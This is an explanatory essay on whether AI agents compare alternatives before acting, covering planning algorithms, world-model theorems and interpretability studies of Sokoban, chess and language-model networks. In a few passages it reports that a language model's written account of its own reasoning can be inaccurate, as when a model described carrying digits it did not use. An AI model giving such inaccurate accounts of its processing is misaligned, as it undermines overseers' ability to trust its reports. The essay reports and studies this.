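For STRIPS, programmers wrote down the effects of each action by hand. More recent agents learn these effects from data, and many predict a compressed numerical code for each situation instead of a picture or a list of sentences. To reach a goal whose code is z_g, such an agent can search for the actions that minimise the expected distance between z_g and the code it predicts H steps ahead. It usually carries out only the first action, observes the result and searches again, as PlaNet (2019) does.

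The search can take a lot of computation, since two choices at each step give 1,024 possible sequences of ten steps. DeepMind's MuZero uses a learned model to search a tree of possible moves and spends most of its computation on the promising branches. Both programs represent alternatives as sequences of codes while deciding what to do.

Dreamer, a successor to PlaNet, trains a policy on imagined sequences of events, and the finished policy then picks actions directly. The policy still needs the part of the model that summarises what the agent has observed, but the agent doesn't have to imagine both corridors when it reaches the fork. Similarly, after being told the new destination, the Q-learning robot could make the four trips in the table in a simulator and switch corridors before setting out. Richard Sutton's Dyna programs of the early 1990s combined real and simulated experience in a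 similar way.

A learned model can make accurate predictions and still be useless for choosing an action. Zhu gives the example of a model that assigns the same code to every situation, and so always predicts the next code perfectly. LeWorldModel, a recent design, prevents the codes from becoming identical by pushing them to spread out in a bell-shaped distribution.

A model can also fail to predict the effects of an agent's own actions. Zhu notes that models trained on video with no record of the actions average over whatever people did, which limits their use for planning. Recording the actions does not always solve the problem. If engineers trained a model on the dispatcher's log, it would learn the misleading 93 percent for the short corridor, and a robot that used the model to search would take that corridor however carefully it compared its options. The engineers would need to add what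 the camera showed, or data from trips on which the choice of route was unrelated to the blockages.

Several designs from 2025 and 2026 combine the model and the policy in one network. DreamZero generates future video together with the corresponding actions, but it generates one future and does not compare several. Fast-WAM is trained to generate both video and actions but can then act without generating the video, and Zhu reports that it performs competitively with systems that do generate it. This suggests that predicting outcomes can be useful mainly for training the network.

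Other recent agents build on language models. WebDreamer uses one to simulate what web actions would do, and researchers have begun to use general-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra to control robots. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a language model writes plans and commands as text, and ordinary software carries out the commands, stores the memory, enforces permissions and decides when to stop. Here the alternatives can appear as sentences that people can read and log, such as "the short corridor may be blocked, so I will take the long one". But small changes to the surrounding software, such as the format of the prompt, can change what the agent does. The written reasoning may also be plausible without reflecting how the model reached its decision.

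### Random walks and unwelcome surprises

Projective simulation, which Hans Briegel and Gemma De las Cuevas introduced in 2012, uses fragments of memory instead of a general model. *The Necessity of Learning for Agency* (Räz, 2016) describes the agent's memory as a network of these fragments, or "clips". A perception activates one clip and starts a random walk through the network, which continues until it reaches a clip that triggers an action. If the action succeeds, the links that led to it grow stronger. In the invasion game, an attacker shows an arrow before moving left or right, and the agent has to learn which move each arrow signals so that it can block the attack.

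The walk through the robot's memories can also combine them into events that never happened. The sight of the fork might activate a memory of the long corridor, then one of a traffic jam, and finally the action of turning into the short corridor. This is a kind of rehearsal, but the walk follows one path at a time and may never visit the option that the robot rejects. In the simplest networks, the sight of the fork leads straight to an action, so the "simulation" is a weighted random choice between actions.

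Active inference, which applies the free energy principle that Beni and Friston use to define agency, compares options more systematically. The agent has a model of what it would observe after each course of action, and its goals take the form of probabilities for what it would like to observe. One part of the score for an action a measures how far the predicted outcomes are from the preferred ones:

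Σ_o Q(o | a) ln [Q(o | a) / P(o)]

where Q(o | a) is the predicted probability of outcome o and P(o) is the preferred one. Lower scores are better. If the robot's preferred probability of arriving on time is 0.9, the short corridor scores 0.31 and the long one 0.04, so it takes the long one. The full score also penalises actions that would lead to ambiguous observations.

Writing goals as probabilities can have odd results. A third corridor that always worked would score 0.11, worse than the long corridor, because on this measure certain success is further from 0.9 than a success rate of 0.8 is. To make the robot prefer certainty, its designer must set the preferred probability very close to 1.

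Some versions of active inference also work backwards from a goal state to rule out actions that make no progress towards it. This saves a lot of computation, but it requires a precise goal and good knowledge of what each action does.

### What each design costs

| Design | What it takes to adjust to a change | Data or preparation | Computing when it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive robot | New wiring, unless its sensors already pick up the change | Design by hand | Very little |
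| Cached values | More trips | Many trips | One comparison of stored numbers |
| Policy with the goal as an input | A new input, if training covered such goals | Examples with many goals | One pass through a network |
| STRIPS | An edited description | Rules written by hand | A search that can grow very large |
| Belief-desire-intention system | A new belief or goal, if a recipe fits | A library of recipes | Little, until it reconsiders |
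| Learned model with search | A new goal or a corrected model | Enough experience to learn the model | Many simulated steps |
| Policy trained in imagination | More imagined practice, if the policy does not already cover the change | Enough experience to learn the model | One pass through a network |
| Projective simulation | More trips | Many trips | A short random walk |
| Active inference | New preferences or a corrected model | A model, learned or written by hand | A score for each course of action |

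No design is best in every respect. A robot that makes the same delivery ten thousand times may as well cache its values, because four wasted trips matter little. If its destination changes every day, it needs either a map or a policy trained on many destinations. If a single failed trip would have serious consequences, a simulator could be worthwhile even if the robot needs it only once.

Formal inference plays a limited part in these designs, though Green's program used it for the whole search. STRIPS proves what is true in each situation but moves between situations by editing lists. The logic of belief-desire-intention systems mostly describes how an agent should behave, and Rao and Georgeff give up some of it to make their systems fast enough. An active inference program that applies the laws of probability to explicit tables arguably reasons formally too. MuZero compares many alternatives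 without deriving its predictions from stated premises.

Language-model agents are harder to classify. They can write a valid argument for taking the long corridor, or pass a problem to a proof checker, but *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* warns that the written argument may not have influenced the choice. One way to check is to change a premise in the text and see whether the robot still takes the same corridor.

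## Must a generally capable agent contain a model of what its actions would do?

A robot trained on deliveries to many rooms can switch corridors as soon as it receives a new room number, without simulating either trip. To do this for almost any errand, it presumably needs a lot of information about the building. In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a theorem that seems to confirm this, with the slogan that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. People often cite the theorem as proof that successful control requires a model.

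The theorem proves much less than that. As Richens and colleagues explain, it makes several strong assumptions and concludes that a regulator which keeps its surroundings as predictable as possible must always respond the same way to the same state of the system. Conant and Ashby treated this fixed mapping from states to responses as a model. But the mapping can give the same response to every state. A robot that always takes the long corridor could then count as a model of the building, even though it would behave identically in any other building.

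### Being good at many goals

Richens and colleagues require more of the agent and reach a stronger conclusion. Their theorem covers environments with a finite number of states and at least two actions. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P. The agent always sees which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other. The delivery building fits this description if, each time the robot enters the short corridor, there is the same probability that trolleys are in the way, regardless of what happened before.

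A simple goal is to reach some state, or to take some action in that state, either now, at the next step or eventually. A sequence of n simple goals has depth n, so "fetch the key card, then open room 12, then return to the charger" has depth 3. An agent can also have an either-or goal, such as a maintenance robot's goal of repairing a machine or finding an engineer.

The agent is a deterministic policy that picks each action based on the goal and the history so far. Its failure rate δ limits how far it falls short of the best possible agent. If δ is 0.04 and the best possible agent would complete an errand with probability 0.5, this one completes it with probability at least 0.48. It must meet this standard for every goal up to depth n. The theorem assumes nothing about how engineers built or trained the agent.

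From such a policy, an observer can estimate every transition probability P in the environment with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.04, the error bound is about 0.10 at n = 50 and about 0.01 at n = 5,000. Long goals can make up for poor reliability, since even an agent that manages only a tenth of the best possible success rate (δ = 0.9) has an error of at most about 0.03 at n = 5,000. The guarantee is weaker for rare events. If a lift fails one time in a thousand, the bound for δ = 0.04 and n = 50 is more than six times that probability, so the robot might treat the fault as impossible.

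### Reading a probability off a choice

In the proof, an observer offers the agent a series of bets. Suppose the agent is a robot with a horn and a light, and the observer wants to know how often the robot gets through the short corridor when it tries. The observer gives the robot a goal it can meet in either of two ways. It can sound the horn, then try the short corridor ten times and get through at most k times, or it can flash the light, then try the corridor ten times and get through more than k times.

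The robot can always find its way back to the fork, and its route back makes no difference to the next attempt. So the only decision that matters is the first one. If the corridor works with probability 0.6, the chances are as follows:

| k | At most k successes | More than k successes | Better first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.17 | 0.83 | Flash the light |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.63 | Flash the light |
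| 6 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Sound the horn |
| 7 | 0.83 | 0.17 | Sound the horn |

The best possible agent switches from the light to the horn at k = 6, which gives an estimate of six out of ten, or 0.6. The observer only has to find out what the robot would do first for each value of k, without watching any trips.

With ten attempts the estimate is rough, because any probability between about 0.55 and 0.65 would produce the same switch. With 100 attempts, the range narrows to between about 0.595 and 0.605. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 is harder to read. It might switch at 5 or at 7, since an option with a probability of 0.37 is still more than half as good as one with 0.63. (Each attempt takes two subgoals, one for entering the corridor and one for the result, so ten attempts make a goal of depth 21 once we include the signal.)

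A robot with false beliefs about the building can't meet the standard. If it thought the short corridor worked nine times in ten, it would flash the light until k = 9. At k = 8, it would be betting on an outcome with a probability of about 0.05 instead of one with a probability of 0.95.

The robot also has to choose its signal before it makes the trips, so the theorem concerns agents that already know their environment. A robot that learns quickly might run errands well after a week in a new building but would do badly at these bets on the first morning. Richens and colleagues accept that where an agent can't learn the dynamics in advance, it will have to do some of its learning while acting.

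The goals in the proof are open to criticism because people don't give robots goals like getting stuck at least four times in ten. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) find this class of goals unnatural and point out that succeeding at them amounts to modelling the individual transition probabilities. To bet well on how often a corridor works, an agent more or less has to estimate the probability that it works, so it is unsurprising that its bets reveal that probability.

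Richens and colleagues anticipate this objection, saying that the proof uses only a small subset of the possible goals and that other sets of simple tasks would probably work as well. They may be right, but the theorem as it stands doesn't cover a robot that is excellent at ordinary errands and very bad at bets.

Goal depth also matters. Richens and colleagues show that agents that care only about the next step need no world model, because they can act perfectly if they know which action is best for each immediate goal. One can't infer the size of the transition probabilities from such an agent's choices, since all the actions could be equally good and the agent could be breaking ties in a fixed way.

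### Agents that fail, gamble or cannot see

Few real agents would meet the same standard on every goal, so Richens and colleagues also tested their method on agents that didn't. They generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random exploration. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee applied to none of them. The method still recovered the transition probabilities fairly well. With a maximum depth setting of 50, the average error was 0.157 for the agents with the least training and 0.034 for those with the most.

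The agents in this experiment were model-based, so each learned an explicit model by exploring and used it to choose actions. The method had no access to that model, so the experiment is good evidence that an observer can recover a model from behaviour alone, but it provides no evidence that an agent trained without a separate model would acquire one.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) shows that complete failure at some goals need not ruin the estimate. It proves a version of the theorem that requires only a low average failure rate across the bets and also covers agents that choose at random. Under this weaker condition, however, longer goals no longer drive the error to zero. If the average failure rate is 0.04, the guaranteed limit on the average error stays above 0.04 however long the goals are.

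If the robot tosses a coin to choose between the horn and the light, it wins with probability 0.5 whatever k is, because the probabilities of the two outcomes add up to 1. So without knowing anything, it does at least half as well as the best possible agent. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) proved that random choice cannot guarantee a better result than this without knowledge. If the failure rate is below 0.5, the observer can find the point at which the robot starts to favour the horn. The error then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, although it is larger than for an agent that never chooses at random.

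Cifuentes also found that simpler bets are enough, in which the agent chooses between a run of successes and a run of failures. A bet on "at most six successes in ten attempts" makes the agent weigh 848 different orders of success and failure. If the corridor works with probability 0.6, a perfect agent prefers to bet on three successes in a row (0.216) over two failures in a row (0.16), but prefers two failures over four successes (0.13). Those two choices show that the probability is between 0.57 and 0.62. For agents that don't gamble and have a failure rate below 0.5, the error with these bets shrinks in proportion to log n / n, which is faster than 1/√n.

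According to Cifuentes, the theorem extends even to agents that can't see which state they are in, such as a robot without any sensors, provided that the goals describe what really happens in the building. The bets set no deadline, so a robot that wanders at random will eventually get back to the fork, and it only has to get the first choice right. It might win a bet without being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes acknowledges that this is odd. A deadline might make the result false, and if the goals concerned only what the robot can observe, a robot to which every place looks the same would need no knowledge of the building.

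Nayebi takes a more natural approach to hidden states by asking what the agent has to remember. Suppose the robot can hear voices at the entrance when there is a crowd, but the fork looks the same every day. If the robot does well on average at bets about the short corridor, its memory at the fork must usually depend on whether it heard voices. This applies only to distinctions that the bets test, so a robot that never has to bet on the kitchen can forget whether it smelled coffee.

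All these versions of the theorem concern what will happen if the agent acts, the middle rung of Pearl's ladder. Nayebi proved that even a perfect agent's choices do not, in general, determine counterfactuals, just as the success rates of the two corridors do not determine whether a robot stuck in one would have got through the other. The exception is an environment without chance, where each action has only one possible result in each state, so the model also determines what a different action would have led to. If an agent needs to reason about what would have happened, these theorems do not explain why.

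### Coping with a changed building

A robot could succeed at every errand and still cope badly when somebody changes something in the building. Suppose the trolleys are always gone from the long corridor when visitors crowd the building. The robot can plan its errands using the probability that one set of circumstances will follow another. Then the manager announces that there will be no visitors tomorrow. If the staff move the trolleys because visitors are coming, the trolleys may now stay in the corridor. If the visitors come because the staff have cleared the corridor, perhaps for an exhibition, turning the visitors away will not bring the trolleys back.

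Richens and colleagues point out that the transition probabilities are almost always compatible with either direction of causation between two things that occur at the same time. An agent can therefore pursue new goals perfectly without knowing which causes which, although it needs to know this to adapt to new circumstances.

*Robust agents learn causal world models* makes this precise for an agent that is told of a change in its environment and must choose well without further practice. The change might fix a variable at some value, shift its value, or be picked at random from several such changes. If the agent makes the best choice after every such change, then for almost all environments its choices determine a causal model of everything that influences its success, including which variables affect which, and how strongly. If its choices are slightly worse than the best ones, the error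 in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to the shortfall, and an observer may miss weak causal links.

The proof again depends on finding the point at which the agent switches its choice. In the building where a crowd fills the short corridor, the long corridor is always clear when there is a crowd and clear two times in three otherwise. An observer tells the robot that the organisers will bring in a crowd with probability q and will otherwise keep everybody out. The short corridor is then clear with probability 1 − q, and the long one with probability q + (1 − q) × 2/3. These are equal when q is 1/4, so a good robot takes the short corridor when q is below 1/4 and the long one when it is above.

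If an observer finds the switch at 1/4 and already knows that the long corridor is clear on crowded days, they can work out that it is clear two-thirds of the time on quiet days. They can find the other probabilities by using other mixtures of changes, starting with whatever directly affects the robot's arrival and then working back to the causes of those factors.

The paper's example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have all had a particular treatment. The doctor can't experiment on them to find out what is different. To judge who is at high risk, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects the patients' diseases and how those diseases produce symptoms.

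The theorem in *Robust agents learn causal world models* assumes that the agent is told about each change, but the paper argues that the result also applies to agents that have to notice changes for themselves, as real agents usually do. Noticing a change is harder than being told about it, and an agent that can adapt using only its senses could also adapt when told, by ignoring the announcement.

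A more serious restriction was that the original proof covers only decisions that don't change the environment, such as a diagnosis. This excludes most of what robots do. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) removed the restriction in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, with a proof for agents whose actions affect their environment.

The original theorem still requires the agent to handle a very large range of changes, because it includes changes to every variable in the environment. A robot that copes with crowds and wet floors but not with power cuts would probably reveal only part of the causal model.

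### What a single good policy reveals

Most artificial agents have a narrower job than these. Reinforcement learning commonly rewards an agent for being in certain states and lets it collect as much reward as it can over time. Harwood and colleagues calculated how much the best policy for one such set of rewards reveals about the environment.

Suppose there are N states and m actions. A policy that picks one action for each state is one of mᴺ possible lists. Imagine an observer who knows nothing about the transition probabilities and regards every possible environment as equally likely. Now take any environment and swap the effects of two actions in some state. Whichever policy was best before, the best policy now is the same list with those two actions swapped. It follows that every policy is the best one in an equal share of the possible environments. Finding out which policy is best therefore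 narrows the possibilities to one part in mᴺ, which is worth N log₂ m bits. (One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.)

The policy supplies the same amount of information for any set of rewards that are not equal in every state. For an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, that is only about 46 bits, while a full description of the environment requires 1,900 independent probabilities. In a state with only two actions, the policy supplies a single bit, which identifies the better action.

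Harwood and colleagues assume that the policy is exactly optimal, has no memory and never chooses at random. Under those assumptions, their result quantifies the difference between a specialist and a generalist. The policy of a robot that does one job perfectly must reflect some facts about its building, but it can leave nearly everything else undetermined. It must reflect the rest only if the robot succeeds at many goals or in many altered environments.

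What an observer can learn also depends on what they know about the agent. A reader can learn about a building from a list of twenty actions written for it only if they know that following the list is the best thing to do there. Likewise, the bets with the horn and the light reveal how often the corridor works only to someone who already has reason to think the robot bets well.

### From containing a model to using one

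Richens and colleagues conclude that there is "no model-free path" to general agents. Their theorem implies that if training produces an agent that is good enough at enough goals, its policy will contain the information in a world model. It does not rule out what engineers call model-free training, in which the agent has no separate world model. Designers who followed Brooks's proposal to let the world serve as its own model would still have to get this information into the agent's policy. Richens and colleagues leave open whether the agent uses the information to plan.

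*An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"* argues that the term "world model" is misleading here because it implies a part of the agent that represents the world and that the rest of its mind consults, whereas the theorems only describe how an observer could reconstruct a model from the agent's choices. It compares them to a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which shows that someone whose choices between gambles are consistent in certain ways behaves as if they were maximising some measure of utility, though they need not have any such measure in their head.

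The same post points out that the reconstructed causal model depends on which variables the observer asks about. An observer could ask a person about sodium, blood pressure and stiff arteries, or about diet, heart disease and life expectancy. Each set of questions would yield a different causal model, and it would be odd to call either one the model the person thinks with.

A robot could pass every test in the proof using only lookup tables. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of a state, an action and a next state. If each bet involves 50 attempts, each combination has 50 possible values of k, so an engineer could store the right first action for every bet in a table with 100,000 entries. A second table with 400 entries could guide the robot from each state towards any other. The robot would look up its signal and then go back and forth until it had made its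 50 attempts. An observer could recover all 2,000 probabilities from the robot, although it never predicts or compares any outcomes.

This robot can only bet, so it is not a general agent. A table that covered all goals would be impossibly large. By Cifuentes's count, even the either-or goals with just two sequences of depth 5 number very roughly 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 followed by 301 zeros. So one might still hope to prove that any agent of realistic size that handles such goals must contain and use something like a model.

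Scott Garrabrant has asked more generally whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. He uses "agent-like architecture" to mean, roughly, a world model, a goal, and a search for outputs that the model predicts will achieve the goal. He thinks a giant lookup table does not refute the idea, because it may be impossible to produce such a table without using an agent-like architecture to fill it in. His conjecture therefore allows the architecture to be in the program itself, in the process that created it, or in whatever selected it from other programs.

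The small table for bets is a problem for this version too. An engineer could fill it in without predictions, by having a robot try each signal many times and recording which won more often. One could reply that trial and error is also a search, and that its results are a kind of world model. On that reading, a wasp that repeats a fixed routine is part of a larger agent that includes the evolution of its ancestors. The conjecture is then probably true, but it amounts to little more than the claim that information about outcomes has to come from somewhere. Defining agent-like behaviour as whatever only an agent-like architecture can produce would be just as unhelpful, since it would make the conjecture true by definition.

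Formal work has so far focused on information. Harwood and colleagues measure how much information a policy must reflect and deliberately make no claim about its form. Nayebi comes somewhat closer to describing structure, showing that if two agents have failure rates close to zero on the same bets and no spare memory, they must draw the same distinctions between situations, even if they encode them differently. If the bets fall into separate groups, the information the agent needs for them divides as well. These results constrain which situations an agent's memory must distinguish, but they don't show that the agent uses its memory to compare possible actions.

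Adlam and colleagues' point about the size of lookup tables gives a less formal reason to expect general agents to use models. A robot that can't store every answer has to work its answers out from something more compact. For the bets on the short corridor, the obvious method is to store the number 0.6 once and sound the horn whenever k is at least 0.6 times the number of attempts. A robot that does this uses a stored prediction to choose its actions, which amounts to using a rudimentary model. The argument makes it plausible that agents with many goals and little memory work similarly, but it doesn't rule out a compact method that involves no predictions.

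The two robots make the same bets until somebody changes what they have stored. With 50 attempts, the robot that stores 0.6 starts to sound the horn at k = 30. If an engineer replaces that number with 0.95, the robot starts at k = 48 instead, and eighteen of its answers change at once. To make the same change in the robot with the table, the engineer would have to edit those eighteen entries separately.

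## Do trained neural networks consider alternatives before they act?

An engineer can distinguish the robot that stores the number 0.6 from the robot that stores a table of bets by changing what each has stored. With a trained neural network, nobody knows in advance where to look, because the network computes thousands of unlabelled numbers, called activations, between input and output. Researchers therefore have to find activations that correspond to something the network will do later, change them, and see whether its behaviour changes to match.

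### Reading a plan and rewriting it

Suppose the delivery robot runs on a network of this kind. Researchers record the network's activations at the fork on thousands of trips and note where the robot went afterwards. They train a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from the activations whether the robot will later pass the kitchen. If the probe does much better than one trained only on the robot's camera images, the activations contain information about the rest of the trip.

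Even if a probe can predict a robot's route from its activations, that information might have no effect on what the robot does. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its outputs far ahead, although counting in twos takes no planning. The researchers studying the robot therefore also overwrite its activations with those for another route. If the robot then takes that route, the activations were helping to steer it.

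Even this shows only that the robot anticipates the route it is going to take. To show that it compares routes, the researchers would have to do two things that few experiments do: find both corridors represented at the fork, and show that changing the information about the corridor it rejects can change its choice.

### Two routes for a box

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that learned the game from 250 million moves of practice. The network was model-free, meaning nobody had given it a separate model of how boxes move.

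For each square of the grid, the researchers trained probes to predict whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. Each probe's only input was the 32 activations that one layer of the network keeps for the square, yet it did far better than a probe given the board. The predictions, drawn as arrows, formed routes from boxes to targets. These routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network sometimes replaced a direct route with a longer one when the direct route turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the probes' predictions of its later moves improved during the wait.

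Bush and colleagues then built 200 puzzles in which the agent could walk a short or a long route to the boxes, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route to a target. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. They changed the activations on the short route to the pattern for "never", and those at the start of the long route to point along it. The table gives the percentage of puzzles the agent solved by the long route after these changes and after random changes of similar size.

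| Layer changed | Agent's path | Agent's path, random change | Box's path | Box's path, random change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| Second | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| Third | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

This is strong evidence that the stored routes control what the agent does, but weaker evidence that it compares them, because the researchers discouraged one route and encouraged the other at the same time.

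Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found the comparison in another network of the same design. They identified 59 channels (sets of activations) that store future moves. Erasing what these channels had carried over from earlier steps lowered the network's puzzle-solving rate by 58 percent. Doing the same to the 37 remaining channels lowered it by 11 percent, while doing it to a random 37 of the 59 lowered it by 41 percent.

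The network builds a route through learned connections that extend it one square at a time in the direction of the push. A wall adds negative values, which travel back along the route and erase it. In a puzzle with two equally good routes for a box, both were active at first. Each tended to suppress the other at the square where they split, and soon only the slightly stronger one was active. When the researchers cut the connections responsible for this suppression, both routes stayed active. So this network holds two options at once and drops one because the other suppresses it.

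The network chooses between routes by something like a race. Its activations do not record how long each route is, but the shorter one usually wins because it links the box to the target first. This method would work badly for the robot at the fork, because it would favour the short corridor, which is less reliable. Nothing in Sokoban happens by chance, so the network never had to compare probabilities.

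The connections that extend a route also encode where a push moves a box, which makes them part of a world model. Richens and colleagues proved that a sufficiently general agent's policy contains such information but left open whether the agent plans with it. This network plans with it, at least in Sokoban. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same mechanism in four other networks they had trained separately. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a simplified Pac-Man game and in a network of a different design, but they say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

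### Chess without a search program

Chess programs traditionally choose moves by searching through thousands of possible continuations. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained networks to play without such a search. They took positions from ten million games and had Stockfish, a leading chess program, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. This produced about 15 billion estimates, which would take one copy of Stockfish more than 24 years to compute. The largest network learned to predict these estimates and reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people, which is grandmaster level. Against other programs it was rated 2299, while Stockfish was rated 2713 at the setting that produced the training data.

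The network can't have reached this level by memorising positions, because it solved 95 percent of 10,000 test puzzles and only about 1 percent of the starting positions had appeared in its training data. It plays without search but still compares alternatives. The network receives a position and one possible move and predicts the chance of winning. A simple program repeats this for every legal move, about 30 in a typical position, and plays the one with the highest predicted chance. Like the Q-learning robot, the system doesn't have to represent where each move leads. Ruoss and colleagues also trained a version that outputs a move directly, and any look-ahead in that version would have to happen inside the network.

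We can't tell from good moves alone whether a network considers alternatives before it acts. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a network that finds Nigel Short's famous long king walk, and calls this an example of long-term planning. The network might have worked out the whole walk in advance, or it might have learned that advancing the king tends to work in positions of that type.

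In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined the internals of the network that proposes moves for the program Leela Chess Zero. They switched off the program's search and selected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker one did not. In one of these, White gives up a knight, which makes sense only because White's rook can deliver checkmate after a black pawn captures the knight.

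The network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares. Jenner and colleagues replaced the activations for one square with those from a slightly altered position. When they did this to the square where White's second move would land, the odds of the correct first move fell by an amount that would turn a 50 percent chance into 13 percent. They compared this with the effect of other squares, excluding the altered square and the square where the first move lands, since both would be expected to matter. The most influential remaining square in each puzzle had an average effect that would turn a 50 percent chance into about 37 percent. A probe could also predict White's second move from the activations with 92 percent accuracy.

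In these puzzles, the network uses information about a move it has not yet made. The researchers chose puzzles in which look-ahead was likely, so the result does not show that the network looks ahead in every position. The tests also followed only the single winning line in each puzzle.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested the same network on 609 puzzles with two good first moves, each of which the network gave a probability of around one half. Disrupting the square for one first move made the network more likely to choose the other. Disrupting the square for that first move's follow-up often had the same effect, even though the follow-up was two turns away. The network's choice therefore depends on what would come after the option it rejects, which is good evidence that it compares the two. Cruz also found weak traces of moves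 as far as seven turns ahead, counting both players' turns, but acknowledges that the experiments can't rule out sophisticated pattern matching.

Looking ahead correctly does not guarantee a good choice. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the network would have played if it had stopped at each of its layers. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer favoured the winning move but the final layer favoured another. The network showed the usual signs of look-ahead on these puzzles too. Most of the winning moves began a line with a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. A separate output of the network estimates the chance of winning, and in 97 percent of cases it rated the position after the winning move above the one after the move the network chose.

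Sandmann and colleagues suspected that training had biased the final layers toward safe play. When they altered the activations to counteract this bias, the network played the winning move in 72 percent of the puzzles. A network can therefore work out where a move leads and still choose a different one because of a learned bias.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but it can represent a rhyming word before it starts the line that will end with it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave their model Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it ended the next line with "a starving rabbit". They found that the activations for "rabbit" were already present at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, so it had not waited until the end of that line to look for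 a rhyme.

The model also had "habit" as a candidate. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that led up to "habit". They also inserted "rabbit" or "green" into 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word 70 percent of the time. A poem about moonlight, for instance, turned to a green meadow. The model thus had at least two endings available and fitted the line to one of them. The experiment does not show that it worked out a line for each ending and chose the better one.

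Hanna and Ameisen count a model as planning only if its representation of a future word causes it to write that word and also causes it to write earlier words that prepare for it. For example, a model can correctly continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an" only if it is going to write "accountant" or a similar word. Among the Qwen-3 models they tested, the two smallest always wrote "a". The 14-billion-parameter model usually wrote "an" when it was correct, and suppressing the model's representation of "accountant" made it less likely to write "an".

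The same models planned less when they wrote couplets. Hanna and Ameisen got the larger models to use a different rhyme about 40 percent of the time by changing activations at the end of the first line. But the change did not lead the models to choose earlier words that made the new rhyme more likely. They were just as likely to reach that rhyme from the line they had written without the change.

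Ma and Rui (2026) show in *Where's the Plan?* that a probe alone can be misleading. They tested models from three families, and in the largest model of each, a probe could predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. They then replaced those activations with ones from a poem that used another rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the other rhyme up to 63 percent of the time, while Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost never did. Those two models relied on the last word of the first line throughout, so they did not need a plan at the line break. The 63 percent is an average over only five pairs of poems, and the rates varied widely between pairs.

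All these models are much weaker than the best ones of late 2026. Hanna and Ameisen found that planning increased with model size, and they suggest that reinforcement learning, in which a model has to continue from its own earlier words, may encourage it further. The weak results for couplets therefore provide little evidence about what current models do.

### Comparing options in words

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. A robot controlled by such a model could write that the short corridor works 60 percent of the time and the long one 80 percent, compare the two in writing, and then take the long one. Each word the model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so it can work out one option, leave it and return to it later. A single pass through the network allows a fixed number of steps, but a model that writes a thousand words gets at least a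 thousand passes. It can also add options that it left out at first, such as a third corridor or the lift.

A written comparison of options is the clearest case of a trained network considering alternatives, provided that the comparison determines the choice. But what a model writes about its own processing can be wrong. When researchers at Anthropic had Claude 3.5 Haiku add 36 and 59, one pathway in the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. When they asked the model how it had got 95, it described adding the ones and carrying the 1. It gave this explanation after the answer, so the case differs somewhat from reasoning written beforehand. However, *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* cites evidence that people can manipulate the content of written reasoning without a corresponding change in what the decision is based on.

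If researchers swap the two percentages in the robot's text and it still takes the same corridor, it may have ignored the alternatives, or it may have compared them inside the network before writing anything. To find out which, they would have to look for representations of both corridors in the network's activations, as Cruz did for chess moves.

### The same question in different words

Some researchers doubt that language models can reason reliably about alternatives, even when they write fluently about them. Grimaldi argues that models trained only on text have not shown that they can consistently answer counterfactual questions about particular cases. When asked whether one patient would have recovered without a treatment, they tend to answer with what happens to patients in general. In the building where a crowd sometimes fills the short corridor, the same mistake would be to say that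 the stuck robot would have had a 0.8 chance of arriving by the long corridor, when the right answer is 1.

Grimaldi accepts that models often answer simple examples correctly, and proposes a harder test. The answer should stay the same when only the wording changes, and should change when the causes do. For the stuck robot, the test might look like this:

| Change to the question | Correct probability that the long corridor would have worked |
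|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| The facts come in another order and the corridors are called A and B | 1 |
| The question mentions that someone has repainted the lobby | 1 |
| The question adds that the long corridor works on 80 percent of days | 1 |
| When visitors come, staff now move the trolleys into the long corridor | 0 |

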